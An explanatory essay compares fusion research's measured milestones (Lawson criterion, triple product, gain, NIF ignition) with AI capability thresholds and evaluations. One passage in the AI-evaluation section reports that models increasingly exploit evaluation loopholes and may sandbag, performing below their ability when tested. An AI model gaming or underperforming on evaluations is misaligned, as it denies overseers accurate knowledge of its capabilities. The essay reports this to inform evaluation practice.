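# Measuring progress toward dangerous AI by milestones instead of dates, with fusion research as the comparison

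## Two ways to say how close a technology is

A claim about how close a technology is usually takes one of two forms. An announced date is a public statement that somebody will reach a goal by a given year, such as "fusion power in 20 years". A milestone metric is a measured quantity with a stated threshold, which shows how far away the goal is but not when it will be reached. Fusion research has a long record of poor date predictions and good measurements. This makes it a useful comparison for artificial intelligence, where companies and governments have to decide in advance which abilities would make a system dangerous and how to tell when a system is getting close to them.

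The best-known fusion date came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva in 1955. He predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades, and Scientific American counted the prediction among the major surprises of the meeting. Amasa Bishop, who directed the US fusion programme in the 1950s, hoped for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", according to ITER's *When fusion was almost there*. Some of their colleagues were more careful, including Edward Teller, who in 1958 compared the state of fusion to that of flying a century earlier and doubted that it would pay before 2000 (Jacquinot 2009, *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*). But optimistic predictions continued. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power’s future*, recalls from 60 years in the field that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes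 were 10 years old, and 30 years away when they were 30 years old.

People still use dates despite this record because they need them. A customer wants to know when to expect delivery, and TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) notes that a company without a clear route to revenue has trouble raising money. Helion Energy, an American startup, announced in 2021 that it would demonstrate net electricity from fusion by 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that 2024 passed without news of a breakthrough. Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) reports that the company has nonetheless raised $1.5 billion, helped by its bold claims. Its contract with Microsoft requires its first power plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028.

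Measured results can also lead to funding. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a competitor of Helion, tested a large prototype magnet in 2021, and the result led to a $1.8 billion funding round, according to an article on the company's own blog (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The US government now runs a programme that pays fusion companies only when they meet defined technical targets (Paz-Soldan, *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*).

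However, a company can move a milestone by changing its definition, much as others have moved their dates. In 2026 Helion changed the stated goal of its Polaris prototype from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Net electricity means generating more than the machine consumes, while the new goal requires only that some fusion energy become electricity. Helion said the industry had never defined the old term well.

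### Fusion and ignition

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most fusion energy research focuses on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen whose nuclei combine to make a helium nucleus and a neutron. These products have slightly less mass than the original nuclei, and the difference is released as energy according to E = mc².

Nuclei carry positive electric charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed. This requires fuel hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, a temperature at which atoms separate into a plasma of free nuclei and electrons. The fuel must also be dense, because nuclei seldom meet in thin fuel, and something must hold it together, because hot fuel otherwise flies apart or cools within moments. Tammy Ma, a fusion scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, lists these three conditions in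 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026): the fuel has to be dense enough, hot enough, and stay together long enough.

Two main kinds of machine try to meet these conditions. Magnetic machines hold a thin plasma for a comparatively long time in a magnetic field, usually inside a doughnut-shaped vessel called a tokamak. Laser machines compress fuel to enormous density for a tiny fraction of a second. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can until it fills with X-rays, which blast away the surface of a fuel capsule, and the recoil crushes the fuel. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, called the magnetic approach "low and slow" and the laser approach "hot and fast".

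Ignition is the state in which the fuel's self-heating exceeds its losses. The helium nuclei produced by fusion heat the fuel if they stop inside it, causing further reactions. Since the 1950s, physicists have been able to use the Lawson criteria to calculate the temperature, density and duration that ignition requires. Laser researchers also use a simpler definition from the US National Academies, under which ignition means that fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. This is the same as a scientific gain, or Q, above 1, where Q is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel or target.

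NIF met the two thresholds for ignition at different times. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) dates ignition in the self-heating sense to 8 August 2021, in an experiment that produced only about 70% as much energy as the laser delivered. NIF met the National Academies' condition on 5 December 2022, with a gain of 1.5, and had reached a gain of 4.13 by April 2025. As of August 2026, it was still the only machine with a gain above 1.

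NIF's December 2022 experiment released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but the lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot, so the result does not make NIF a power plant. The gain was 1.5 relative to the laser energy delivered to the target, but less than 0.01 relative to the electricity the lasers drew. Both figures are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which energy input it counts.

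Knowing the goal does not guarantee a good estimate of the effort either. John Nuckolls, who proposed laser fusion at Livermore in the 1960s, predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough, but it took two million.

### How evaluators measure AI capability

AI has no equivalent of a plasma thermometer, so developers and outside evaluators give a model tasks and see how many it completes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It might be several hundred biology questions with known answers, or a collection of faulty programs that each count as repaired once they pass automatic checks. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

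A score of 70% means little on its own, so evaluators often compare it with a human baseline, the result people achieve on the same tasks under stated conditions. Students with ten minutes and no internet access would score far lower than specialists with a full day and a library, and a headline that a model "beats humans" could refer to either group.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. A model may fail a task when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can run code or use more computing power to work through intermediate steps. Evaluators also build scaffolding, extra software that helps a model plan, use tools or check its work. A poor score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did too little to elicit it. This matters especially for safety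 testing, because someone who wants to misuse a model may try harder than the testers did.

For that reason, a benchmark score is best read as a lower bound on what a model can do, provided that the scoring is sound. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can push a score above the model's true ability. It also finds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during an evaluation. In fusion research, an instrument may be badly calibrated, but the temperature of a plasma does not depend on why somebody is measuring it.

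### What counts as dangerous

The safety policies that AI companies have published since 2023 narrow the meaning of "dangerous AI". According to Bengio and colleagues, most of these policies cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Several, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, add the automation of AI research, since it could bring the other dangers forward. Some also include loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The EU's AI Act is broader and refers to "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

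A capability threshold is a level of ability, written into a company policy or a law, at which a developer must take extra safety measures. It forms the first half of an if-then commitment. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological weapon, then the developer will strengthen its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Some policies even call for halting development.

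Most companies describe these thresholds in words. OpenAI's highest tier covers models that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". No benchmark measures that, so somebody has to judge which test results would amount to it. xAI and the startup Magic set thresholds on benchmark scores instead, which are easier to check, but they then have to show that the chosen score corresponds to the danger. In fusion, the threshold is a gain of 1, so measuring the gain shows whether it has been reached. AI developers have to infer from test results whether a model has crossed a threshold, and in 2025 several of them added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had done so.

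### The usual comparison between fusion and AI

Writers who compare fusion and AI mostly have in mind the joke that fusion is always 20 years away. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) repeats the joke and says the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work.

Unlike fusion in the joke, AI has recently progressed faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the general public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had all expected slower progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Eighteen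 months is a short record beside fusion's seven decades, but it is enough to show that nobody can assume AI will have fusion's delays by analogy alone.

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a longer argument that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and is probably further off. According to the post, scientists fully understand the physical laws behind fusion, agree that an existing blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. The post says that AGI has no agreed underlying rules, that the general opinion is that its existing blueprints will not work at any scale, and that its largest projects cost tens of millions. It argues that anyone comparing the two on these terms would expect fusion to come first.

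Commenters disputed this on several grounds. One argued that track records matter more, and that AI experts tend to overestimate how long progress will take. The author replied that people had been predicting thinking machines since Charles Babbage and had always been too optimistic. Another commenter said the post should have compared the cost of a giant reactor with the whole field's spending on AI chips over a similar period, not with the cost of training a single model. A third noted that the giant broad-gauge railway planned by Nazi Germany was never built, though it needed no dramatic new technology, while people did land on the Moon. A fourth pointed out that uncontrolled fusion is decades old and only controlled fusion is hard. AGI might be more like a fusion bomb than a reactor, since it could sustain itself once built.

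AI developers have since settled the point about money by announcing data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The point about physical laws still stands, but it supports a different conclusion from the one in the post. Knowing the laws let fusion researchers rule out hopeless designs and say how far the others fell short, but it did not get them a reactor on time. Similarly, the lack of such laws for AI is no evidence that a dangerous system is far away, but it does mean that one could be close without anybody being able to show it.

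Unstated conditions also caused part of the quarrel. One commenter denied any consensus that tokamaks would provide "practically-useful energy", and the author replied that nearly all experts thought Q above 1 was possible. Both could be right, because they were talking about different achievements. The problem is worse for AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, complain that the term lacks a precise meaning. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no short definition. A forecast of AGI by 2030 therefore leaves open what would have to happen for it to be true. The abilities in the safety policies are narrower, and evaluators can test for them without first agreeing on what general intelligence is.

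### Three jobs for a metric

A milestone metric can describe the present by placing different systems on one scale. It can support a forecast if the quantity has changed steadily enough to extrapolate and people know which value matters. It can also trigger action if someone has promised to act once the measurement crosses a threshold. The American programme that pays fusion companies for reaching technical targets works this way, and so do if-then commitments in AI.

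A metric may do one of these jobs well and another badly. Fusion researchers often compare experiments by the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's density, temperature and confinement time. It describes the approach to ignition well but is misleading in laser fusion after ignition, because the fuel in the best NIF experiments burns so strongly that it blows apart sooner, and the triple product falls as the energy gain rises. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's triple-product record with the August 2021 experiment and track the gain instead.

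Plasma measurements were never enough to forecast commercial fusion power. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) call the Lawson criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercially viable. Plasma measurements also could not have predicted the loss of funding that Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, blames for much of the delay. He says budgets collapsed after energy prices fell in the late 1980s, and the programme stagnated for 20 years.

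AI metrics divide in a similar way. Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people revised their expected dates for advanced AI in November 2026 after a report from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A measurement of this kind can inform forecasts, but it obliges nobody to act unless a policy or law refers to it. Uplift studies have nearly the opposite strengths. They compare how well people do a task with a model's help and with ordinary resources such as the internet, so a study of novices attempting steps in weapons work bears directly on a capability threshold. But a series of studies that find no uplift gives little idea of when a later one will.

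## How fusion researchers calculate the distance to ignition

In 1955 John Lawson, of Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, wrote a classified report on the conditions that a useful fusion reactor would have to meet. He compared the energy that hot fuel gains with the energy it loses and worked out when the gains would cover the losses, leaving open how to build such a reactor. His analysis became public in 1957. Physicists still use it because it applies to any machine that works by heating its fuel, whatever holds the fuel in place. Wurzel and Hsu go through the derivation, which is mostly school algebra, in their original review.

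### From reaction rate to ignition

When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they produce a neutron and a helium nucleus and release 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The neutron carries 14.1 MeV of this out of the plasma, because it has no electric charge and a magnetic field cannot hold it. The helium nucleus, or alpha particle, carries the remaining 3.5 MeV. It is charged, so it can stay in the plasma and heat the fuel through collisions. Only about a fifth of the energy is therefore available to keep the fuel hot.

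The amount of self-heating depends on how often nuclei fuse. Suppose each cubic metre of fuel contains n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The number of reactions per second is then (n/2) × (n/2) × ⟨σv⟩, where ⟨σv⟩ is the reactivity, a measure of how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Multiplying by the alpha particle's energy, Eα, gives the heating power in each cubic metre:

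self-heating = ¼ n² ⟨σv⟩ Eα

The plasma loses energy at the same time. Its electrons swerve as they pass nuclei and give off X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). The power lost this way is C n² √T, where T is the temperature and C is a known constant.

Both expressions contain n², so the comparison depends only on temperature. In cool fuel the reactivity is tiny, and radiation removes more energy than self-heating adds. As the fuel gets hotter, the reactivity at first climbs much faster than √T, and self-heating overtakes radiation at 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius, so the minimum is about 50 million degrees. Below it, deuterium-tritium fuel that lets its radiation escape cannot ignite at any density, even with perfect insulation. Laser fusion can ignite at a slightly lower temperature because the dense fuel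 around the hot centre traps most of the X-rays. The centre of a National Ignition Facility (NIF) capsule needs to reach only about 4 keV before fusion heats it further.

Real plasmas also leak heat by conduction. Physicists describe the leak by the energy confinement time, τ, which is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. A tokamak can sustain a plasma for much longer than its confinement time, just as a heated house can stay warm all winter even though its heat would leak away within hours if the boiler stopped.

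Each particle in the plasma has an average thermal energy of 3/2 T, if T is in energy units. There is one electron for every nucleus, so a cubic metre holds 3nT of heat and loses 3nT/τ every second. If radiation is small enough to ignore, the plasma ignites when self-heating at least matches this loss:

¼ n² ⟨σv⟩ Eα ≥ 3nT/τ

Dividing both sides by n and rearranging gives the ignition condition:

nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩ Eα)

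The left side is the Lawson parameter, density multiplied by confinement time. The right side depends only on temperature, so a plasma's temperature is enough to calculate the Lawson parameter it needs.

At 15 keV, or about 174 million degrees, the reactivity is roughly 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second. The top of the fraction is 12 × 15 = 180 keV, and Eα is 3,500 keV, so the condition becomes:

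nτ ≥ 180 / (2.7 × 10⁻²² × 3,500) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ s/m³

A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than ordinary air, must therefore hold its heat for about 1.9 seconds. At twice the density, it would need half the time. Including the energy lost as radiation (bremsstrahlung) raises the 1.9 seconds only to about 2.0, because at this temperature the plasma heats itself much faster than it radiates.

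### The triple product

The Lawson parameter is meaningful only alongside a temperature, so a chart of it needs two axes. Multiplying it by the temperature gives the triple product, nTτ, which can be plotted on a single axis. The triple product has a practical meaning for magnetic machines because nT is proportional to the plasma pressure that the magnets have to contain.

Wurzel and Hsu calculate that deuterium-tritium fuel needs a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³ to ignite, at a temperature of 14 keV. The fuel can release as much fusion power as it absorbs in heating at about a sixth of that, 4.6 × 10²⁰. The lowest Lawson parameter for ignition occurs at a higher temperature, about 26 keV, but designers of magnetic machines aim for 10 to 20 keV because the fuel needs less pressure in that range.

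The same calculation applies to other fuels. Deuterium and helium-3 produce fewer of the neutrons that damage a reactor's walls than deuterium and tritium do, but igniting them would take about 18 times the triple product and a temperature of 68 keV.

Very different machines can meet the same condition because density and time trade off against each other. In its best experiment, in 1997, the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, held about 3 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre with a confinement time of half a second. NIF's August 2021 experiment lasted 89 trillionths of a second, but its fuel was about 500 billion times denser than JET's. Temperature does not trade off in this way, because nuclei that are too cold barely fuse, however many there are and however long they stay together.

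### Four kinds of gain

The triple product describes the condition of the fuel, while gain compares the energy that comes out with the energy put in. Fusion researchers use four versions of gain, which differ mainly in the input they count. Suppose a magnetic machine draws 100 megawatts of electricity and its fuel produces 70 megawatts of fusion power. With the efficiencies that Wurzel and Hsu treat as typical, 70 megawatts of heating reach the plasma vessel and the fuel absorbs 63.

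| Gain | What it compares | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Fusion power with the heating that the fuel absorbs | 70/63 = 1.1 |
| Scientific gain | Fusion power with the heating delivered to the vessel or target | 70/70 = 1 |
| Wall-plug gain | Fusion power with the electricity drawn | 70/100 = 0.7 |
| Engineering gain | Electricity left over for the grid with the electricity the plant uses itself | (56 − 100)/100 = −0.44 |

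The 56 megawatts in the last row come from the plant's steam turbines, which turn about 40% of the 140 megawatts of heat they receive into electricity. That heat is the fusion power plus the original heating. The machine has reached scientific breakeven, but the plant still generates 44 megawatts less electricity than it uses.

The general formula for a plant like this is:

engineering gain = (turbine efficiency) × (heating efficiency) × (Q + 1) − 1

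The magnetic machine needs a scientific gain, Q, of about 2.6 just to supply its own electricity, which is the point where its engineering gain is zero. A laser plant whose lasers turn 10% of their electricity into light needs a Q of about 24. A commercial plant would need a much higher Q, and Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is at least 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers. They use the name "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight, only for a wall-plug gain of 1.

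NIF is far from this point. Its record experiment, in April 2025, had a wall-plug gain of less than 0.03 if its lasers drew about as much electricity as they did in December 2022. NIF is a research facility, and a power plant would use more efficient lasers.

Breakeven is not necessary for net electricity either. A machine that recovered 95% of its output energy as electricity, and returned electricity to the plasma at 90% efficiency, could in theory export power with a Q of 0.5. Steam turbines cannot come close to 95%, so such a machine would have to generate electricity another way. A company's claims about scientific gain and its claims about net electricity therefore need separate checks.

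### How the record is compiled

Researchers calculate the triple product by measuring or inferring its three parts, because no instrument measures it directly. Laboratories do this in different ways, so Wurzel and Hsu had to set common rules before they could put decades of experiments on one chart.

Fusion researchers accept, with few exceptions, only values from peer-reviewed publications. The density, temperature and confinement time must come from a single experiment, or from several that closely repeat one another, so a laboratory cannot combine the highest temperature from one run with the best confinement from another. In magnetic machines, the values should also come from a steady period that lasts longer than the confinement time, although the publications on some older experiments lack the detail needed to check this.

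Wurzel and Hsu make assumptions where data are missing. The chart uses the peak temperature at the centre of the plasma, but some teams reported only an average, so Wurzel and Hsu multiply a tokamak's average by two. If a team measured only the temperature of the electrons, Wurzel and Hsu assume the nuclei were equally hot, provided the two had time to reach the same temperature. They also recalculate confinement times from JET and the Japanese tokamak JT-60U, because these teams treated the energy spent on warming up the plasma differently from American teams.

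Laser experiments are harder to measure because everything happens in a tiny space within a fraction of a billionth of a second. Researchers work out the temperature from the arrival times of neutrons and the duration from the length of the neutron burst. They infer the pressure partly by comparing their measurements with computer simulations.

The thresholds also need adjusting because the algebra above assumes clean fuel at a uniform temperature, while a real plasma is cooler at the edge and contains impurities that radiate extra energy. Wurzel and Hsu therefore draw each threshold for magnetic machines as a band that covers the range of impurities designers expect in two future tokamaks.

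The table below shows some of the results, including figures from the 2025 update. TFTR was a tokamak at Princeton. MagLIF is an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico that crushes a metal cylinder of magnetised fuel with a pulse of electric current.

| Experiment | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR, May 1994 | 44 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.28 |
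| TFTR, February 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| JET, October 1997 | 28 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| NIF, August 2017 | 4.5 | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.03 |
| MagLIF, 2018 | 2.6 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | Not listed (no tritium) |
| NIF, August 2021 | 10.9 | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.69 |
| NIF, December 2022 | Not listed | Not listed | 1.5 |
| NIF, April 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | 4.13 |

JET also set records for the total energy from a single experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023. These came from long pulses, and the gain was lower than in 1997, at 0.33 and 0.37. The JET team designed the experiments to prepare for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, not to raise the gain.

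NIF set its current record on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). The previous record was 5.2 megajoules, set in February 2024. The April experiment retested a capsule design that had earlier produced 5 megajoules, and the laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery. The second attempt yielded over 70% more with nearly the same laser energy, so a machine's record may be well above its usual performance.

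*NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) reports that the record still stood when NIF's users met in February 2026. At the same meeting, the facility's director said that damage to the optics had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) describes a plan to restore 2.05 megajoules in the last quarter of the fiscal year and a later upgrade to 2.6 megajoules, which should bring yields above 30 megajoules, or a gain of about 12. The upgrade's announced start date of 2032 depends on funding.

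### Where the triple product misleads

MagLIF's 2018 result sits on the chart's line for scientific breakeven in magnetic machines. That line assumes a temperature of around 20 keV, but the MagLIF fuel reached only 2.6 keV, where deuterium and tritium fuse hundreds of times less readily. The fuel's density and confinement time were high enough to bring the triple product up to the line despite the low temperature, but they could not make up for how much less readily the fuel fused. Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to look closely at the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

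A temperature can also be too high to be useful. TFTR holds the triple-product record for tokamaks, but JET reached a far higher gain with a lower triple product, and TFTR had reached a higher gain nine months before its record experiment. In that experiment, the nuclei were at 43 keV, above the range of roughly 10 to 30 keV in which a higher triple product should bring a higher gain. The electrons were at only 12 keV, although the derivation assumes that electrons and nuclei have the same temperature.

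NIF's experiments of August 2017 and August 2021 had almost the same triple product, with the earlier one slightly higher, but the 2017 experiment returned 3% of the laser energy and the 2021 experiment returned 69%. The 2021 fuel had ignited and heated itself to 10.9 keV, which shortened the confinement time. Ignition at 10 keV also needs only about a third of the triple product needed at 4 keV, so the 2021 experiment passed its threshold with a triple product that would have been too low for colder fuel.

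After ignition, gain depends mainly on how far the burn spreads into the surrounding fuel. The triple product does not measure this, so researchers switch to gain.

Gain is also measured in different ways. For lasers it is a ratio of total energies, while for tokamaks it is a ratio of power levels, which researchers may average over different periods. On one day in 2021, JET ran two similar experiments, one with a gain of 0.38 averaged over two seconds and the other with a gain of 0.33 averaged over five.

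Some published fusion records do not measure the distance to breakeven. In August 2026 the Californian company Fuse Energy Technologies announced the highest neutron yield of any commercial fusion company, 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot, according to Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*. Even if every neutron came from a deuterium-tritium reaction, that is less than 4 joules of fusion energy, and the yield does not show how much energy went in. Neutrons also do not prove that the fuel was hot. In some of the earliest fusion experiments, instabilities in the plasma produced neutrons by accelerating a few nuclei into others, a process that could never have scaled up to breakeven.

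### Two definitions of ignition

The 16 months between NIF's two ignition dates, August 2021 and December 2022, show what happens when one word covers two thresholds.

Wurzel and Hsu use a version of the self-heating definition that requires the alpha particles to have deposited at least 1.4 times the energy contained in the hot centre by the moment when fusion is fastest. At that level the burn begins to spread into the colder fuel around it. A 1997 National Academies review found that laser researchers did not agree on what ignition meant, and settled on the comparison with laser energy because it is easier to check.

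Some improvements help with only one of the two conditions. Getting laser energy into the capsule more efficiently, for example, could raise the gain even if the fuel burned exactly as before. In practice, laser experiments meet the two conditions at nearly the same point, because less than 1% of the laser energy heats the centre of the fuel. Only a spreading burn can make up for a loss that large, so a laser experiment effectively has to ignite in the self-heating sense before it can break even.

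In August 2021, NIF described itself only as "at the threshold of fusion ignition", according to World Nuclear News' *Laser fusion approaches the milestone of ignition*. The following year, NIF researchers reported that they had exceeded the Lawson criterion for ignition. An experiment in September 2022 reached a gain of 0.59, and NIF reached the gain of 1.5 in December.

Anyone who promised to release money or introduce a new rule "when fusion reaches ignition" could have defended either date, even though the measurements were not in doubt. They would have needed to specify which quantity counted and what value it had to reach.

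### What made the measurement work

Lawson derived his threshold from theory, decades before anyone reached it. In 1957 the British machine ZETA achieved a triple product of about 9 × 10¹⁴, roughly one three-millionth of what ignition requires. Because the threshold came from the physics of the fuel, nobody could relax it when progress was slow, and it did not change when NIF missed its 2012 deadline for ignition. Researchers have since refined the calculation in ways that others can follow. In their 2025 update, for example, Wurzel and Hsu changed how they treat the duration of laser experiments. This tripled both NIF's plotted values and the threshold, so NIF was no closer to ignition than before.

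The triple product also has the same units for every machine, so a tokamak and a laser can appear on one chart even though their fuel densities differ by a factor of hundreds of billions. The comparison is inexact because the usual method for laser experiments ignores some losses and gives higher triple products than the method for tokamaks. This is one reason each type has its own threshold line. Readers have to compare each machine with its own line instead of ranking all the machines by triple product.

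Gain can measure progress even after ignition. It rose from 1.5 in December 2022 to 2.4 and then to 4.13, improvements that a test showing only whether fuel had ignited could not have recorded. A laser power plant would need a gain of about 100.

It is also hard to raise the gain without improving the machine, because a laboratory has to get more fusion energy from the energy it delivers and cannot train for the measurement or learn the answers in advance. The triple product is easier to get wrong. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a design sometimes overstate it, especially in unpublished material, by using the pulse length instead of the confinement time. A pulse can last much longer than the plasma holds its heat, so this mistake can make a poor result look close to breakeven.

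Other people can catch such mistakes because the data are public. Wurzel and Hsu publish their tables and the code behind their charts, and readers have since pointed out an ambiguous equation and supplied missing dates. But when the update appeared in August 2025, seven of NIF's eight experiments with a gain above 1 had not been described in detail in a peer-reviewed journal. A paper on the type of capsule behind the latest records came out in *Physical Review Letters* in October 2026, according to the website Fusion Energy Base, which Wurzel founded. Even before that, anyone could check the record gain of 4.13 by dividing the fusion energy, 8.6 megajoules, by the laser energy, 2.08 megajoules. Brunton gives the gain as 4.2 because his slides put the laser energy at 2.05 megajoules.

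## What fusion measurements showed while the schedules slipped

Fusion researchers could calculate how far they were from ignition, but this did not make their schedules reliable. In 1976 the US government published a plan that aimed for a demonstration power plant in 1998 if the money and the results arrived on time. Congress never funded the plan in full. In 2010 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began a two-year campaign to reach ignition at the National Ignition Facility (NIF). Congress did fund NIF, which still reached ignition nine or ten years late, depending on how ignition is defined.

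### The 1976 plan and its conditions

The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) sets out five versions of the programme, called Logics, instead of a single deadline. Its planners expected the pace to depend on how badly the country needed fusion, what priority it gave the work, how much it spent, and how well the physics and engineering went. They drew up several versions because others would decide the first three.

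| Logic | How the programme would run | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: Level of effort | Research for basic understanding, at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never | No estimate |
| II: Moderately expanding | New projects wait until money is available | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: Aggressive | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
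| IV: Accelerated | Researchers work on a great many problems at once | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: Maximum effective effort | The government grants every reasonable request at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners used Logic III as their reference case and worked out its budget year by year. The slower Logic II would have cost more in total than Logic IV because the government would have paid the programme's running costs for 12 more years.

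Even with Logic III's budget, 1998 was the earliest likely date for the demonstration reactor. The planners intended to review the tokamak in 1979 and rate its physics and its engineering as good, fair or poor. If they then decided to wait for more information before choosing the next large machine, the reactor could slip to 2004.

The plan also lists 21 areas in which researchers had to make progress before anyone could build the reactor. Only four are in plasma physics, such as keeping impurities out of the plasma and understanding how the fuel burns. The other 17 include superconducting magnets, tritium handling, materials, maintenance and economics. Researchers could raise the triple product without learning whether a reactor's walls would last.

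Funding soon fell behind the plan. Logic III called for $430 million in the 1979 fiscal year, but the government expected to spend $356 million on magnetic fusion that year, a shortfall even before allowing for inflation, according to *Fusion* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress.

The plan became law in October 1980, when President Jimmy Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant around the end of the century. Ronald Reagan took office three months later and declared the energy crisis over, and the government never carried out the Act. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) compares later funding with Logic III, under which spending was to peak at about $1 billion in 1995, in 1978 dollars. Congress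 provided $365 million that year, and inflation had roughly halved the value of the dollar since 1978, so the programme received less than a fifth of the planned amount.

Logic III also relied on a series of machines. After the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, the government was to build a reactor to test ignition, another to test engineering and materials, and an experimental power reactor that would generate net electricity. It built none of them. In 1990 an official panel proposed a new target date of 2025 and said the annual budget should rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress instead cut the budget to $244 million in 1996 and told the Energy Department to stop organising the research around a schedule, and the restructured programme had no target date.

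People remembered the date better than its conditions. By 1979 the Energy Department's budget requests mentioned reactors that "might be operational in the first decade of the next century". GAO complained that the department did not balance such phrases with a clear account of how far the research had got. The 1980 Act made one of the five options a national goal, and the goal stayed on record after the money did not arrive. Even Stephen Dean, who had chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, later used the date as shorthand. *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016), published by AIP's FYI, reports his view that NIF was repeating the history of the magnetic programme, which the government had promoted in 1980 with a deadline of 2000, but does not mention the budget that the deadline assumed.

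### Would more money have been enough?

Dean attributes the delay mainly to politics. In *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, he argues that by 2002 fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years, but that the government had failed to manage and fund it for that purpose. He points to the fusion power that researchers could produce in the laboratory, which rose 100 million-fold between 1975 and 1995, to more than 10 megawatts. Part of the increase came from switching to deuterium-tritium fuel, which the main American tokamaks of the 1970s could not use, but the machines had also improved enormously. In his 2004 paper, Dean adds that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by then if the government had built the proposed Compact Ignition Tokamak.

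Dean helped write the plan and later led a foundation that promotes fusion, so he had reason to defend it. He is still right that nobody could have built a demonstration plant in 1998 without the machines that were supposed to come first. But a lack of money does not explain why earlier dates slipped.

In the 1950s, researchers predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years because they wrongly thought a hot plasma would be fairly simple to confine. In the 1970s, dates slipped even as annual federal funding for fusion grew from about $75 million in 1973 to an estimated $500 million in 1979, after the Arab oil embargo made energy a national priority. Fusion received nearly one and a half times as much money in the last six of those years as in the previous 23 years together.

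In 1970, officials told Congress that they would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. In 1973 they said the programme was slightly ahead of schedule and would reach scientific breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 they expected breakeven in the mid-1980s. For laser fusion, they said in 1975 that breakeven would come in fiscal year 1978, and in 1979 they forecast 1984 to 1988. GAO reports that Livermore's best laser in 1978 would have needed more than 100,000 times its neutron yield to break even.

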